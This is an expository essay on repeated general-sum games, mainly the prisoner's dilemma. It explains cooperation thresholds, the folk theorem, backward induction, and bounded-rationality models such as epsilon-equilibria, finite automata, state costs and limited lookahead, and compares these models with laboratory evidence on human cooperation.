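# When agents of bounded rationality prefer to cooperate in repeated general-sum games

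## The repeated game and the condition for fully rational players

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, and each can see what the others did before. Repetition matters most where their interests partly conflict. A firm that undercuts its rival, or a neighbour who accepts help and gives none, gains at once but may lose later if the other side stops cooperating. Whether the later loss outweighs the gain depends on how the players reason. Classical theory assumes that they look ahead indefinitely, remember everything, compute the best strategy exactly and expect the same of each other. Players of bounded rationality lack some of these abilities. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, traces the literature on them back to the economist Herbert Simon and calls "bounded rationality" "something of a catch-all phrase", since it covers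 almost any departure from the ideal. Each kind of departure needs its own model, and the fully rational player is the benchmark for all of them.

### A single round

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry credits the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the name to the mathematician Albert Tucker. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R. If both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

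The donation game is a simple version. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a larger benefit b; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With c = 1 and b = 3, the numbers of the running example, a player's own payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 0 |

This is a general-sum game, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. The two payoffs add up to 4 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 0 if both defect, so the players can do better or worse together. In a zero-sum game such as chess they could not, so they would have no reason to cooperate.

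When the game is played once, defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does (3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both players get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

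### Repetition and the weight of the future

In a repeated game, the players play the same game, called the stage game, over multiple rounds. A strategy is a rule that picks a move after every possible history of play. Three strategies are common in the literature. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move last round and otherwise defects.

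To compare streams of payoffs, theorists multiply next round's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the payoff after that by δ², and so on. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) notes that δ can measure the players' impatience or the probability that another round takes place, and the arithmetic is the same either way. The discounted payoff that a player expects from the next round onward is called the continuation value, and the whole case for cooperation depends on it.

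Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A player who defects now earns T once. From then on the partner defects for ever, and the best remaining course is to defect as well and collect P each round, for a total of T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

T − R ≤ (δ/(1−δ)) (R − P).

The left side is what defection gains today. The right side is the continuation value it destroys. Solving for δ gives

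δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example the threshold is 1/3. At δ = 1/4, cooperating for ever is worth 2.67 and defecting is worth 3, so defecting is better. Cooperating is better at δ = 1/2, where it is worth 4 against 3, and at δ = 0.9, where it is worth 20 against 3. Waiting to defect later does not help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round. The threshold is surprisingly low. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperation can be sustained in a game that lasts one and a half rounds on average.

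The threshold depends on the payoffs. For the common textbook values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates a threshold of 1/2 in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* He warns that an experimenter who sees learning agents defect at δ = 0.4 and cooperate at δ = 0.6 has measured the game's threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

Milder punishments can require more patience to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat retaliates for only one round, so a player facing it might alternate between defecting and cooperating. In Garrido-Merchán's game, alternating gives a higher payoff than steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3. In the donation game this threshold is 1/3, the same as for grim trigger, because T − P equals R − S. Win-stay, lose-shift requires δ above c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the running example.

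A threat should also be one that the player would want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats that fail this test by requiring that the two strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies never produce. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, once somebody has defected, both players defect for ever, and a player who cooperated alone would lose 1 and change nothing. Tit-for-tat generally fails, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose that δ = 1/2 and the partner has just defected once by accident. Retaliating starts an endless exchange of alternating defections worth 3.33 to the retaliator, whereas ignoring the defection restores mutual cooperation, worth 4.

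### Many equilibria

Patience makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, describes these outcomes. It concerns any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of play and that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields those payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this for subgame-perfect equilibrium in all two-player games, and in games with more players under an extra condition. James Friedman had already given a simpler proof for outcomes that both players prefer to the one-shot equilibrium, in which any deviation sends the players back to the one-shot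 equilibrium for good. Grim trigger applies his construction to the prisoner's dilemma.

In the running example, a partner can hold a player down to 0 by always defecting. So (2, 2) is an equilibrium payoff for patient players, and so is (2.5, 0.5), which results when one player defects every second round and the other always cooperates. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is getting 0 forever.

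Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the current round and doesn't raise it in later rounds. Garrido-Merchán concludes that saying two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated prisoner's dilemma conveys almost nothing without specifying which one.

All of this assumes that each player sees the other's moves. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, point out that in this case the players need not know δ exactly, provided both know that it lies above the critical value. They also show that when each player instead receives only a private, independently noisy signal of the other's moves, perpetual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that holds for all high discount factors at once.

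### A known last round

Cooperation between fully rational players also requires a game with no known last round. Suppose both know that the game will last exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no continuation value to protect, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both foresee this in round 99. Nothing they do then can change their payoff of 0 in the last round, so defecting again brings 1 more than cooperating, and both defect. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, shows that mutual defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each player gets a total of 0 instead of the 200 they would get if both cooperated in every round.

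The backward induction argument applies to a game of a million rounds as much as to a game of two. The players don't need to know exactly when the game will end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gregory Kavka's observation that a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to start the argument. The argument fails if the game has a constant probability of continuing after each round, because then no round is ever known to be the last.

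The conclusion is hard to believe as a prediction, because people who play long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with an uncertain end, except in the final few rounds. The backward induction argument also requires each player to be certain that the other will reason correctly at every later stage, even after a long run of cooperation that correct reasoning would have ruled out. Bounded rationality could therefore plausibly make cooperation easier, rather than harder, by disrupting backward induction.

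### Three meanings of "prefer"

The statement that an agent prefers to cooperate can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

"Prefer to cooperate" may mean that cooperating is a best reply to the partner's policy. Whether it is depends on that policy, which is held fixed. In the running example, cooperating is a best reply to grim trigger when δ is at least 1/3. It is never a best reply to a partner who cooperates unconditionally, because the player can defect forever without being punished.

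It may mean that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so that each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Two grim-trigger players meet this standard when δ ≥ 1/3. Two players who always defect also meet it, and the equilibrium concept alone does not favour either pair.

Or it may mean that agents who start out behaving differently, and adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, learn to cooperate and keep cooperating. Learning can lead away from an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium of the running example when δ is at least 1/3, but Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, find that agents who learn from their own rewards do not settle on it. Above the threshold, an agent that plays against tit-for-tat and explores a little learns that retaliating brings less reward than cooperating, and drifts towards unconditional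 cooperation. Tit-for-tat fails to be subgame perfect for the same reason.

Learners stay longer in some of the outcomes they can settle into than in others. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) uses a heuristic argument to estimate the discount factor above which learners spend more time in cooperation than in mutual defection. The estimate rises when learners experiment more and falls when mutual cooperation has a higher payoff.

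Experiments with people show the same gap between what can be an equilibrium and what players learn to do. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, nearly all of them on prisoner's dilemmas with a random end. By the seventh repeated game, 14% of subjects cooperated in the opening round when mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did when it could. Meeting the equilibrium condition clearly raises cooperation, but about half the subjects still defected in the opening round when it was met.

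Their explanation is that a player cannot be sure what the partner will do. Suppose a player thinks that the partner plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. In the running example, playing grim trigger then earns 2q/(1−δ) − (1−q) and always defecting earns 3q, so cooperation is the better bet when q ≥ (1−δ)/(2δ). Dal Bó and Fréchette call the range of beliefs below this value the basin of attraction of always defecting. More generally, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at a given outcome. They also report the opening-round cooperation that their regressions predict for a game equivalent to the running example, with payoffs rescaled:

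| δ | Belief q needed to cooperate | Predicted cooperation, first repeated game | Predicted cooperation, fifteenth repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | none is enough | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62% | 81% |

Beginners hardly react to δ. As players gain experience, they cooperate less where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium and more where a small amount of trust makes it worthwhile. At δ = 0.5, well above the threshold of 1/3, about half still defect after fifteen games. The regressions assume that δ has a smooth effect, so these figures are good evidence for the trend but cannot show whether cooperation jumps at a particular value of δ.

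When a sufficient condition for cooperation holds, cooperation follows in the stated sense, but it may still occur by some other route when the condition fails. In the running example at δ = 0.4, the condition for win-stay, lose-shift fails while grim trigger still works. The grim-trigger threshold is unusual because it is also necessary. No strategy punishes harder, so steady mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium below it. For learning, the condition may concern the starting point instead of the payoffs. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) models a population in which successful strategies spread, and its sufficient condition is that the initial mix of strategies lies inside a certain set.

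### Bounds on rationality, and penalties in the objective

The benchmark player can fall short in several ways, each of which changes the comparison between today's gain and tomorrow's loss:

- A tolerant player stops looking for a better strategy once the possible improvement is smaller than some amount ε.
- A player with little memory cannot count the rounds or store the whole history, and so cannot carry out every strategy that the classical argument considers.
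- A player with short lookahead weighs only the next n rounds when choosing a move.
- A player who sees noisy rewards may punish an innocent partner or overlook a real defection.
- A player who learns by trial and error does not know the game at all and has only its own past payoffs to go on.

Some of these limits can take the form of a cost. A regulariser is a term added to an agent's objective that penalises some feature of its policy or of the policy's consequences. The agent then maximises

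expected payoff − w × penalty,

where the weight w sets the strength of the regulariser, and w = 0 gives back the original player. The penalty may describe a real burden, such as the effort of remembering, or a designer may add it on purpose to steer what an agent learns. Either way the stage game stays the same while the best replies can change, and the equilibria with them.

Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, analyse a simple case in which memory is penalised. Their players are perfectly patient and maximise their long-run average payoff. Each strategy is a machine with a number of internal states, a move attached to each state, and rules for switching state after the partner's move. Each state reduces the player's payoff by a fixed cost k. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.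 When two grim trigger machines meet, neither ever enters its punishing state, so either player can switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates, still earn 2 per round, and avoid the k for the second state. The partner could then defect without being punished. Grim trigger is therefore no longer an equilibrium for any k > 0, while mutual defection, which needs only one state, is an equilibrium for every k.

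Cooperation can survive if the players use the punishing state. Muhammad and Joseph construct machines that open with a fixed number of mutual defections, which serve as a password, and cooperate afterwards. With a single opening defection, such a machine is win-stay, lose-shift that starts by defecting. In the running example, two of them earn 2 − 2k each. A player who switched to always defecting would exploit the partner every second round and earn 1.5 − k. The pair is therefore an equilibrium as long as k ≤ 1/2, and by their general formula no pair of machines sustains lasting mutual cooperation at a higher k. This works only if the players choose their machines once and for all. If they can replace them during play, each will want to discard the opening state as soon as the password is over, and mutual cooperation then fails at every positive cost.

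## Games of known length: players who tolerate small losses or cannot count the rounds

Backward induction starts from the last round, where defecting gains T − R and brings no later loss. In the running example this gain is one point, compared with 200 points for steady cooperation over H = 100 rounds. A player might forgo it because one point in 200 is too little to matter, or because the player cannot tell the hundredth round from the ninety-ninth. Economists proved theorems based on both ideas in the 1980s. A model from 2026 adds a third possible reason, that a player cannot change its conduct in the last round without changing it in every other round.

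### Tolerating a small loss

Suppose that the partner plays grim trigger and a player plans to defect for the first time in round t. The defection gains T − R at once and costs R − P in each of the H − t rounds that remain. The player's total payoff changes by

(T − R) − (H − t)(R − P).

In the running example, defecting for the first time in round 98 changes a player's total by −3, in round 99 by −1 and in round 100 by +1. Only defecting in the last round raises the total, from 200 to 201. That is a gain of 0.01 per round, so a player who accepts being within 0.01 per round of the best possible strategy has no reason to abandon grim trigger.

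Roy Radner built an equilibrium concept on this observation in 1980, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can raise its average payoff by more than the tolerance ε by changing strategy alone. With ε = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Two grim-trigger players are in ε-equilibrium when

ε ≥ (T − R)/H,

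and the tolerance they need shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

Radner studied a cartel of firms in an industry with a fixed lifetime. He found that if the lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given length of time. Every approximate equilibrium is close to ordinary competition if there are many firms and the lifetime is short.

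In the donation game, cooperation can also last for any number of rounds. Both players cooperate through round k and defect afterwards, and any earlier defection triggers permanent defection. The best deviation is to defect in round k itself, which gains one point and loses nothing later, because the partner would defect from the next round anyway. A tolerance of 0.01 per round therefore supports cooperation for 100 rounds, for 60 or for one. Any smaller tolerance supports no cooperation between players who do not randomise, because whoever cooperates last could gain at least one point by defecting in that round instead.

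Tolerance for small losses thus makes cooperation one of many approximate equilibria. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, prove that in long games between patient players who tolerate losses up to a fixed size, every outcome the folk theorem allows is an approximate equilibrium, including lopsided outcomes in which one player exploits the other.

### The loss at the moment of choice

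The loss of 0.01 per round is one point averaged over 100 rounds, but 99 of those rounds are over when the player makes its last choice. In round 100 it gets 3 by defecting or 2 by cooperating, so cooperating gives up a third of what it could still get. Benoît and Krishna themselves raise the objection that a loss that is small relative to the payoff of the whole game can be large relative to the payoff that remains.

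Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, propose a stricter version of ε-equilibrium. After every history, the player's action must give a payoff within ε of the best reply's, with both payoffs valued at that point. In a donation game of any length, grim trigger meets this condition only if ε is at least 1.

The two measures can differ greatly, as a calculation in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) shows. The paper's players discount the future and forgive a first defection after a spell of mutual defection, if enough rounds remain. The loss they must tolerate to sustain cooperation is δ^(H−1)(T − R) measured from the start of the game, and T − R measured at the moment of choice. In the running example, with δ = 0.9 and H = 100, these are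 about 0.00003 and 1. Forgiveness changes neither figure, because no punishment can follow the last round.

The measure taken from the start also makes impatience appear to help cooperation, the reverse of what happens in the infinitely repeated game. In one of their examples, with 20 rounds and a temptation gain of 5, a player with δ = 0.9 needs a tolerance of 0.675, whereas a player with δ = 0.45 needs almost none. This happens only because an impatient player cares little, at the outset, about round 20. When round 20 arrives, both players face the same gain of 5, which seems a good reason to prefer the stricter measure.

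Tolerating small losses is also harder to justify in the two-action game, where defecting in the last round is about the easiest improvement to find. The usual justification is that looking for a better strategy takes effort, so a player may reasonably stop looking when little remains to be gained.

### Cooperation for pennies

Both objections are much weaker when players can cooperate by degrees. Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, studies finitely repeated smooth games, in which actions and payoffs vary continuously, as when firms choose how much to produce. He proves that a very small tolerance supports full cooperation until very near the end, and that even play in the last few rounds hardly depends on how small the tolerance is.

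The mechanism is easier to see in a smooth version of the donation game, where each player chooses a gift x from 0 to 1 that costs the giver x² and brings the partner 3x. A full gift has the same cost and benefit as cooperation in the running example. If either player ever gives less than the agreed amount, both give nothing from then on. Suppose the players tolerate a total loss of 0.01, measured at the moment of choice.

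In the last round they can sustain a gift of 0.1, because withholding it saves only 0.01. Each player then nets 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. In the round before, a player who withholds a gift forfeits that 0.29, so the players can sustain a gift of up to 0.55, which costs 0.30. One round earlier, the cooperation still to come is worth 1.63 to each player, more than the cost of a full gift, so full cooperation is possible in that round and every earlier one.

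| Total tolerance | Gift, fourth round from the end | Third from the end | Second from the end | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller shortens full cooperation by one round. This is possible because players can make small gifts, and the giver of a gift near zero loses very little compared with what the partner gains. Even a tiny tolerance therefore allows a gift that the partner would not want to lose, and the threat of losing it supports larger gifts in each earlier round. Benoît and Krishna give a general version, which they credit to Chou and Geanakoplos. If the one-shot equilibrium of a continuous game is inefficient, any positive total tolerance is enough to restore the folk theorem for long games. In the two-action game, cooperation cannot begin if players won't give up a whole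 point, because even the smallest act of cooperation requires that.

### Machines that cannot count to the end

In Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* (1985), players maximise their payoffs exactly, but they can use only strategies that a small machine, called a finite automaton, can carry out. Muhammad and Joseph use machines of this kind. The machine has no clock, so it can behave differently in round 100 only by passing through different states on the way there.

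A machine with s states, where s is less than H, that plays against grim trigger either first defects by round s or never defects. As long as the machine cooperates, so does grim trigger, so the machine receives the same input after every round and its next state depends only on its current state. If it cooperates in each of the first s rounds, it has either visited all of its states, in which case every state prescribes cooperation, or returned to an earlier state and entered a loop of states that all prescribe cooperation. In both cases it cooperates for the rest of the game.

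A defection in round s gains T − R and costs R − P in each of the remaining H − s rounds. Earlier defections cost more. Grim trigger, which needs two states, is therefore a best reply to itself when

(H − s)(R − P) ≥ T − R.

In the running example this condition becomes 2(H − s) ≥ 1, which holds whenever s is smaller than H. If both players have at most 99 states, grim trigger is an exact equilibrium of the 100-round game. A 99-state machine that defects can earn at most 199, one point less than by cooperating throughout. With 100 states it could defect in the last round and earn 201.

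A similar result holds for a player that has no states to manage but remembers only the last m rounds. After m rounds of mutual cooperation, its memory stays the same for as long as cooperation continues, so it defects by round m + 1 or not at all. Even a player that remembers 98 rounds cannot wait until round 100 to defect for the first time.

These conditions depend on two assumptions. The first is that players choose their machines before the game and keep them. A player who could swap machines in round 99 would need only two states to cooperate once more and then defect. The second is that players have no clock and must count rounds with their machines' states. Counting to 100 takes 100 states, and seven bits of memory can represent 128. The model does not cover players who can track the rounds with a wristwatch or a screen that displays the round number.

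### Larger machines, and a price on states

Neyman's 1985 theorem also covers machines that are large enough to count. Take any whole number k. If the game is long enough, and each machine has at least H^(1/k) and at most H^k states, then some equilibrium in randomised strategies gives the players payoffs within 1/k of the cooperative ones. For k = 3 and H = 100 the upper limit is a million states. (The theorem leaves open whether 100 rounds is long enough.)

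Such machines could easily count to 100, but in this equilibrium they need their states to recognise each other's moves. Players choose at random among many machines, which exchange long, irregular sequences of moves, and a machine that responds wrongly to a sequence sets off punishment. Recognising every possible sequence takes a great many states. A machine that used some of them to count would respond wrongly to some sequences, and the one point it could gain in the last round doesn't make up for the risk of punishment.

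In 1998 Neyman extended the result to much larger machines. The cooperative payoffs are again among the equilibrium payoffs of long games, along with the others the folk theorem allows, if the logarithm of the smaller machine's size becomes negligible compared with H as the game gets longer. The other machine may be of any size, so one bounded player is enough.

The logarithm of the number of states is the machine's memory in bits, so the theorem requires a memory that is small compared with one bit per round. Some such limit is unavoidable, because a machine with a separate state for every sequence of moves the partner might have made can carry out any strategy, and if both players have such machines, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome. For 100 rounds such a machine has about 10³⁰ states but only 100 bits of memory, which would fit on a sheet of paper with one mark for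 each round. The theorem therefore covers machines with a very large number of states, but only while their memory is still modest.

So far the number of states has been limited, but using more of them has carried no penalty. Suppose instead that each state reduces the player's total payoff by k. Cooperating with grim trigger until the last round and then defecting gains one point but takes 100 states, 98 more than grim trigger itself, so it lowers the player's total if k is above 1/98. But when both players use grim trigger, a player also gains by dropping its punishing state, which goes unused, just as in Muhammad and Joseph's infinitely repeated game.

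Their remedy, an opening defection that serves as a password, also carries over. Two win-stay, lose-shift machines that start by defecting earn 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, which comes to 198 − 2k. A player could change to one of two rival machines:

- Always defecting takes one state and exploits the partner every second round, for 150 − k.
- Cooperating from round 2 to round 99 and then defecting takes 99 states and earns 199 − 99k.

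No other strategy earns more than 198 before the charge, so the pair is an equilibrium when k lies between 1/97 and 48. The upper limit works out to 0.48 per round over 100 rounds, close to the limit of 1/2 in the infinitely repeated game. The lower limit exists only in games of known length, where players count the rounds if the charge per state is below that limit.

### One probability for every round

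*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) rules out the last-round defection by restricting the plans a player can form. In its "simple Nash equilibrium" (SNE), a player chooses one lottery and draws from it afresh at every decision. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each draw determines whether the player does what grim trigger prescribes or the opposite. A plan is therefore a single probability p of following grim trigger, which stays the same in every round, even after a defection. A pair of plans is an SNE if neither player can gain by changing only their own p.

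Seven proves that full grim trigger, with p = 1 for both players, is an SNE exactly when

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

If the partner follows grim trigger with certainty and the player lowers p slightly below 1, the player will depart from grim trigger with a small probability, and the first departure is about equally likely to fall in any of the H rounds. That departure gains the player T − R. It is followed by between 0 and H − 1 rounds of punishment, or (H − 1)/2 on average, each of which loses the player R − P. Lowering p slightly therefore does not benefit the player when (R − P)(H − 1)/2 is at least T − R, which is the condition above. Lowering p a lot makes early departures more likely than late ones, so the average punishment is longer and the change is even less attractive.

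The running example meets the condition in any game of two or more rounds. With H = 2, a player who follows grim trigger with probability p against a full grim-trigger partner expects a payoff of 2 + 4p − 2p², which peaks at 4 when p = 1. Cooperating in the first round and defecting in the second would earn 5, but no single value of p produces that plan. For the textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, full grim trigger is an SNE in games of three or more rounds.

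Cooperation here is a best reply only among plans that differ in a single number, p, and these plans exclude much besides last-round defection. Always defecting is not among them, since it would require p = 0 before the first defection and p = 1 after it. So the two players cannot both have the plan of always defecting, although that is an equilibrium in all the other models. The result also depends on using grim trigger as the rule to follow or reverse. If the rule were instead to play grim trigger for 99 rounds and defect in the last, following it with certainty would also be an SNE of the 100-round game. The theorem describes players who adopt or abandon a rule as a whole. It doesn't explain why they would hold this rule, or why a player who knows it is the last round could not make an exception.

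### What people do

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, provide the best evidence on how people behave when they know the length of the game. They re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one at New York University. Students in the new experiment played 20 or 30 repeated games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The game had an easy and a difficult version. In both, mutual cooperation paid 51 points per round and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the difficult version, these payoffs were 87 and 5. Games lasted either four or eight rounds, and each student played only one of the four combinations of version and length.

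The table gives each of the conditions derived above for these payoffs. It also gives how likely a player must think it is that their partner plays grim trigger for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff, calculated as in the previous section but for a known number of rounds. The cooperation rates are from the sixteenth repeated game onwards, when players are experienced.

| Version | Tolerance needed, points per round | Largest machine for which grim trigger is a best reply | Full grim trigger an SNE? | Belief needed | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, last round |
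|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 9 | none | no | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 4.5 | 5 states | yes | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 3 | 3 states | yes | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 1.5 | 7 states | yes | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

Cooperation was lowest in the difficult four-round game, as all the conditions predict. But almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version, so full grim trigger describes experienced players poorly. In the easy games, defecting in the last round earned 12 more points if the partner cooperated and 17 more if the partner defected, a gain of between four and eight cents. At least 96% of last-round choices in those games were defections. People evidently do not tolerate a loss of even a few cents when the better move is obvious, which supports the objection to measuring the loss as an average over the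 whole game.

Tolerance of small losses explains the earlier rounds better. With experience, most students came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round and then defects, but defects immediately if the partner does so first. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first repeated game to 89% in the last. Two players using these strategies form a cartel of limited duration, which Radner's concept allows. The best threshold depends on when the partner will stop cooperating, which a player can only guess. Some of the most popular strategies in this game were not the best available, but the expected loss from using them was small. Embrey and colleagues read their results as support for Radner's approach, though they did not design the experiment to test it.

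The machine models describe the laboratory results less well. Students who cooperate in round 4 and defect in round 8 can count to eight, so a limit of seven states or fewer does not describe them. Neyman's theorems for larger machines concern games whose number of rounds grows without limit, so they yield no prediction for eight rounds. A single p for all rounds does not fit the students' behaviour either. It would spread first defections fairly evenly over the game, but in the easy eight-round game cooperation mostly broke down at the very beginning or near the end.

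Researchers have often attributed the higher cooperation in longer games to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this idea directly by choosing payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game require the same belief of 41%. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, students should have cooperated more in the longer game, but first-round cooperation did not differ significantly. A longer game seems to help mainly because it raises the value of cooperation while the risk stays the same, since a conditional cooperator can lose to a defector only once. The result is also some evidence against limited foresight as the main explanation, at least for the first round.

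Experience changes behaviour in two opposite ways, which explains why earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. Beginners often defect early or switch back and forth. As they learn to use threshold strategies, they cooperate more in the opening rounds, and average cooperation can rise. But the best reply to a partner who stops cooperating in round m is to stop in round m − 1, so cooperation gradually comes to break down earlier. In the easy eight-round game, excluding breakdowns in round 1, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. First-round cooperation was still close to 90% after thirty games.

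One of the older experiments was similar to the running example. It had eight rounds, and the temptation gain was two-thirds of the gain from mutual cooperation, compared with one-half in the running example. In the last repeated game its subjects played, 87% cooperated in the first round and 23% in the final round, and the first defection came in round 6 on average.

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that fully rational players may also find it worthwhile to cooperate until near the end if there is even a small chance that they face a committed conditional cooperator. To see how much such cooperators matter, Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each student, simulated play without the most cooperative students, and found that cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster. Payoffs mattered far more, since cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games when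 the simulated students from the easy eight-round game played the difficult one instead. In the easy game, cooperation survived in the early rounds even after 1,000 games, but it was still declining slowly, and it is unclear whether it would eventually disappear.

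## Players who look only a few rounds ahead

Foresight can encourage or discourage cooperation. In a game of known length, players who can look ahead to the last round reason backward from it and defect. Players cooperate when the end is uncertain because they foresee that defecting would reduce their later payoffs. A player that looks only a few rounds ahead can follow only part of either line of reasoning, so whether it cooperates depends on what it assumes about its partner and about the rounds it can't see.

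### Planning over a moving window

The simplest player of this kind has a lookahead of n rounds. In each round, it finds the plan that maximizes its total discounted payoff over the current round and the next n rounds, giving no value to anything later. It carries out only the first move of that plan, then plans again in the next round with the window shifted forward by one round.

Suppose that the partner plays grim trigger. With n = 0 the planner compares T with R and defects. With n = 1 it can defect now, which brings T and then P, or cooperate now and defect in the next round, which brings R and then T. (Cooperating in both rounds looks worse, because the window ends before the partner could retaliate.) So it cooperates now when R + δT ≥ T + δP, that is, when

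δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This threshold, 1/3 in the running example, is the same as for a player who looks ahead forever. At δ = 1/2, cooperating now and defecting in the next round is worth 3.5, while defecting now is worth 3. At δ = 1/4, the values are 2.75 and 3.

A longer window doesn't change the threshold. If the planner moves its first defection from k rounds ahead to k + 1, the value of the plan changes by

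δᵏ[δ(T − P) − (T − R)].

Below the threshold, every delay in defecting makes the plan worse, so the planner defects at once. Above it, every delay improves the plan, so the best plan is to defect in the last round of the window. But the window moves forward each round, so the planner never reaches the last one and cooperates forever, always intending to exploit its partner n rounds later.

The planner does better this way than by following its plan. At δ = 1/2 and n = 1, the plan would yield 2, then 3, then nothing, for a discounted total of 3.5, whereas cooperating for ever yields 4. Its behaviour is therefore a best reply to grim trigger, though it results from the planner wrongly predicting its own moves.

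One round of lookahead is enough only because grim trigger retaliates immediately. Longer lookahead helps when the partner starts defecting only d rounds after the first defection, perhaps because it checks its accounts only occasionally. A planner with lookahead n < d then sees gains from exploitation in every round of its window and no punishment, so it defects however patient it is. With n ≥ d, it cooperates when δᵈ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the running example with a delay of three rounds, the planner needs a lookahead of at least 3 and a δ of at least 0.69 to cooperate.

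Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested how well people solve this problem. Their subjects played games with a random end against a computer that they knew played grim trigger. With the payoffs used, the threshold was 1/2 for any lookahead of one round or more. Among students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. People with no lookahead who cared only about money would have defected throughout, so most of these students seem to have looked at least one round ahead.

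They were much worse at carrying out the best plan. Across three groups of subjects, only 1–3% made the right choice in every round. A substantial minority cooperated at first and then defected in a round that they guessed would be the last, and this became more common with experience. These people carried out the defection that the window planner keeps postponing. About half the students cooperated at least once after they had defected, which cannot raise their payoff against grim trigger.

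### Two planners

Suppose that two window planners meet, and each assumes that the other plans over the same window in the same way. In every round, both reason as if they were starting a game known to last n + 1 rounds. Backward induction leads them to expect defection throughout that game, so they defect in every round they play.

The length of the window makes no difference here. Two planners who look a million rounds ahead always defect, although two players with unlimited lookahead can sustain cooperation at δ = 1/3. In every round, the planners treat the end of their window as the last round of the game, which prevents cooperation just as a real last round would.

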